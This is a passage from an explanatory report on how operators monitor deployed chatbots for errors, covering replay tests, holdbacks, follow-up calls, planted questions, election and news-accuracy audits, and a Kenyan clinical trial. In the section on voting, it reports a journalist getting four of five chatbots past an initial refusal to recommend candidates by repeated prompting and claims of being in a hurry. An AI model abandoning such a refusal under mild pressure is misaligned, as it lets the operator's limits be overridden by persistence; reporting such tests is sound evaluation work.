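**Replaying old questions** on two versions takes fewer questions than comparing two periods, because the versions can be compared on each question. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 questions per version if each version gets different ones. If both get the same questions, and the new version fails 6% that the old one got right but gets 3% right that the old one failed, about 780 are enough. Replay also shows changes that an average conceals. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4 points between March and June 2023, but 12% of its answers changed.

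A replay works less well for long conversations, because users wrote their later messages in response to the old version's answers. **A randomised holdback** avoids this problem by keeping a random group of users, say 5%, on the old version for some weeks after a launch. The same news, deadlines and seasons affect both groups, so a lasting difference in their scores comes from the new version. A holdback could have isolated the effect of Claude Code's lower default reasoning in March 2026, but it would not have found a fault in servers that both groups used.

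**A breakdown by topic and language** can reveal a fault that barely shows in the overall average. Suppose 4% of a council's questions are in Welsh, and the error rate for those rises from 6% to 30%. The overall rate rises by less than a point, which would take about 10,000 labelled answers per period to detect, while about 40 Welsh answers per period would be enough to detect the rise in Welsh errors. But an operator that tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should confirm any apparent rise on new answers before acting on it.

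## Which errors does monitoring miss, and what other checks find them?

Monitoring misses errors that do not appear in the log, such as a refund that never arrived. It also misses errors that are in the log but that nobody recognises, such as a wrong fee that the judge also accepts. Finding either kind requires information from outside the conversation, such as a payment record, a phone call weeks later or an expert with a better source. These checks usually cost more or take longer than automated scoring, and they miss some errors too.

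### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' complaints about monitoring for NIST, the US standards institute. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, reviewed 87 papers, and grouped what they heard and read by theme. They did not test any monitoring method, so their work shows what practitioners worry about but not which methods work.

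Practitioners worried about the burden of collecting feedback as well as the lack of ground truth. One attendee said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people respond. That is too sweeping, since ratings on some services are mostly positive, but the people who respond may still not represent all users.

Attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. An operator already has response times, conversation lengths and thumbs ratings in its own logs, while the result of a benefit claim may be in another department's database. Dashboards therefore tend to fill up with numbers from the operator's logs.

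### Seven gaps and seven checks

The costs in this table are rough estimates, which assume £30 an hour for ordinary staff and £60 for experts.

| What monitoring misses | Check | Cost | Delay | What the check still misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the transcript, such as whether a refund was made | Outcome records | Weeks of programming, then little per case | Hours to months | Whether the outcome was the right one |
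| Harm after the conversation | Delayed follow-up | £5 to £10 per person reached | Weeks | People who don't reply, or still don't know |
| Errors that the chatbot and judge share | Expert review | About £20 per answer | Days | Facts the user left out, and experts' own mistakes |
| Conversations that privacy rules keep from reviewers | Planted questions with known answers | About £20 to write each one, little to repeat it | Hours | Problems nobody thought to plant |
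| Rare but severe errors | Incident reports | Little to collect, perhaps £240 to investigate each | Days to years | Harm that nobody reports |
| Failures in small language or user groups | External audits | Mostly paid by the auditor | Weeks or months | How often real users meet the error |
| People who left or never asked | Randomised field trials | The highest, with thousands of people to contact | Months or years | Rare harms, and later versions of the chatbot |

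Most of the checks can cover more than one gap. For example, an operator can plant questions in Welsh, and a field trial can also measure harm that occurs after the conversation.

### After the conversation ends

Suppose an online shop's chatbot told 2,000 customers last month that it had refunded them, but the payment system shows refunds to only 1,940. The chatbot told the other 60 (3%) something false, which nobody could detect by reading the transcripts alone. Matching the chatbot's log to the payment records requires a shared customer or order number, which the log may not contain.

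The payment records don't show whether the shop owed those 1,940 refunds. They also leave out customers the chatbot wrongly refused, because the chatbot promised them no payment and the shop made none. To find those customers, someone has to compare the refusals with the shop's rules.

When no database records the outcome, the operator can ask users later. Suppose a council phones 500 people six weeks after they asked its chatbot about a benefit. It reaches 300, and 24 of those (8%) lost money because of a wrong answer. The rate among all 500 could be anywhere from 4.8%, if none of the other 200 lost money this way, to 44.8%, if all of them did. Trying those 200 again would narrow the range much more than phoning another 500 people.

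Repeated phone calls can keep patients from being lost to follow-up. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial at Kenyan clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) phoned patients 3 and 14 days after a visit and kept trying daily if nobody answered. They lost track of only 90 of about 9,700 patients.

### People who are not in the log

A log covers only people who used the chatbot during the period logged. It leaves out those who had already given up on it, those who had never heard of it and, in a workplace, staff who take their questions to another chatbot on a personal account, which was one of the worries Rao and colleagues recorded.

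An operator can include these people by randomising the offer of the chatbot and then measuring everyone, whether they used it or not. Suppose a council writes to 10,000 households about a benefit, and a random half of the letters include access to a new chatbot. Of the households offered the chatbot, 30% use it. Later, 23% of that half have claimed successfully, compared with 20% of the other half. If the offer changed results only for households that used the chatbot,

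effect per user = (23% − 20%) / 30% = 10 percentage points

The 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the effect per user could be from about 5 to 15 points. Both halves need a letter about the benefit, because otherwise the measured effect of the chatbot would include the effect of reminding people that the benefit exists.

### Errors that a random sample rarely contains

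Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, and one in 20,000 recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. That is about 50 such answers a month. A random sample of 1,000 answers has a 95% chance of containing none of them, and reviewers would have to label about 60,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If one in ten of the people affected complains, the operator gets five reports a month, which is far more useful than a sample that contains no dangerous answers. But the operator can't tell from five reports whether the chatbot gave 5 dangerous answers or 500. To find out, the operator can search the log for other answers with the same mistake.

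Public incident databases are an even worse guide to frequency. According to Rao and colleagues, attendees said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. The databases also use different criteria.

Incident reporting can miss small harms to many people. If a chatbot tells 5,000 people that a form takes 20 minutes when it takes an hour, they lose over 3,000 hours between them, but probably none of them will file a report.

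### Shared mistakes and private conversations

When the chatbot and judge make the same error, an expert will find it only by using a better source than they did, such as the council's current list of charges instead of its outdated page on parking permits. Hiding the judge's verdict until the expert has decided also helps. In the Kenyan trial, two doctors independently reviewed each possible treatment failure, and a third decided when they could not agree. Experts should see some answers that the judge passed, as in stratified review, because any errors the judge shares with the chatbot will be among them.

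To test with planted questions, staff send the live chatbot questions whose answers they have already verified, through the same channel customers use. The fixed questions that detect changes in quality can also be used here to find mistakes that may have been there from the start. Reviewers can read the whole exchange because nobody's privacy is at stake.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, generated more than 22,000 such questions about public services and matched them to answers on GOV.UK, though it put them to language models and not to a government service. The models were generally accurate, but each made some serious mistakes. One told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which it is not. In another test question, a small charity asked about its tax deadline, and the same model gave the standard deadline without asking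 for the charity's legal form, which determines the right one.

The charity question shows why planted questions are hard to write. Real users leave out facts that matter, and a question that staff have tidied up may be easier for the chatbot to answer than the original.

Operators can also learn something from private conversations without reading them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of real conversations, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed aggregate results. These results can show what people ask about, but an expert can't use them to check whether a particular answer was true. More detailed breakdowns would help, but they would also increase the risk of identifying someone.

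### Seven chatbots on how to vote

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, the broadcaster NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Some of the evidence came from an ongoing test of seven chatbots run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, describes the test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers asked about 63 close races, using the exact wording of questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected more than 150,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features.

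In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Counting these errors separately is good practice because a single error rate gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong deadline.

On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about one time in three, Copilot about one in four and ChatGPT about one in ten. The other four chatbots averaged about 7%, assuming all seven gave the same number of answers.

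The researchers also tested a smaller language group by asking voting questions in Spanish. They got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An operator that scores only completed answers would leave these failures out of its accuracy figure.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its API, the interface for programmers. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against those on the website and found them comparable. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since an app can add instructions and tools that the API lacks, but the comparison suggests this doesn't explain most of the errors.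 Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

In a separate test, NPR's reporter pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but four supplied lists of candidates after two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". That is probably true, and it makes the test poor evidence of how often this happens, but the test still shows that a little pressure can overcome the refusal.

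### Why an audit's error rate is not the live error rate

Outside auditors choose their own questions, and chatbot users mostly ask about other things. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations in its Claude app concerned elections or voting in one recent week. If all of those conversations were about voting logistics and went wrong a third of the time, as in the test, they would add only 0.17 percentage points to the share of US conversations that contain an error.

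The audit doesn't cover the other 99.49% of conversations. If an audit finds an error rate *e* on kinds of question that make up a share *c* of live traffic, the live error rate lies between *ce* and *ce* + (1 − *c*). Here, the live error rate could be anywhere from 0.17% to 99.66%.

The mix of topics matters even among voting questions. In this invented example, the auditor asks mostly about registration deadlines, while voters mostly ask where to vote.

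| Question | Share of audit | Share of live voting questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration deadline | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Opening hours | 25% | 30% | 8% |
| Where to vote | 25% | 60% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 15.5% in the audit, 7.3% live |

The operator could make this adjustment because it knows what people ask, but outsiders usually can't. Autocomplete suggestions are a sensible substitute, but they reflect what people type into a search engine, and people may write longer messages to a chatbot. Live users can also ask follow-up questions, which may lead the chatbot to correct a mistake or make another.

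The marking matters as much as the mix. Several other audits in 2026 also tested election answers:

- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes one by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.
- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.
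- Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, requested guides for addresses in every US county, and 48% of the time the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in.

Gardner's test found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all its questions. These figures can all be correct because each counts something different.

Audits can also go out of date while they are still running. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI switched from written summaries to lists of links partway through the study, unevenly across topics. One attendee at a NIST event complained that outside evaluations are often one-off. Some organisations are trying to change that, including the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which presents *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* as the first in a series of reports on its chatbot benchmark.

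If an auditor shares the chatbot's wrong answers, the operator can search its log of live conversations for the same questions and count how many people received the same mistake.

### Journalists mark the news

The largest audits rely on people who know the subject. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, who assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages.

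The EBU reports at least one significant problem in 45% of answers from four assistants. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%, so quoting 45% as the share of false answers more than doubles the reported figure. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a similar number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

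Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the marking wrong. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was calling for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news, and cited the same October 2025 figures. The chatbots had changed by then, and the audit itself had already found some improvement on the BBC's earlier study.

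### A trial that followed patients for two weeks

Agweyu and colleagues measured satisfaction, expert-rated quality and outcomes in the same trial, although they tested an assistant for clinicians rather than a chatbot for the public. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, read what a clinical officer (a clinician with a three-year diploma) typed into a patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda Health clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

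| Measure | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Median patient satisfaction | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but the two groups contained different shares of each clinic's patients. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers found 23% lower odds of failure with the assistant, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The assistant may therefore have had a modest benefit, but the trial didn't show that it did.

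By contrast, experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the assistant, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Agweyu and colleagues also mention an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, in which a nearly identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. An operator who had only these reviews might well have expected the assistant to improve patients' health.

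Several things could explain the gap. Most patients had fevers or infections, and many would presumably have recovered anyway. Officers could also copy the assistant's text into the record, which might improve the notes more than the care. They often ignored its warnings, too. In 1,000 consultations with a red signal, they followed the advice fully in 19.5% and not at all in 23.2%, although experts rated over 90% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so.

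Patient satisfaction did not show whether the assistant helped or harmed care. Patients never saw the assistant, and the 826 surveyed were equally satisfied with or without it.

The assistant cost about 4 cents per patient to run, surely far less than the phone calls needed to measure its effect. The results came out in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled. By then, OpenAI had long since replaced GPT-4o with newer models. Even this trial was too small to compare rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as it enrolled.
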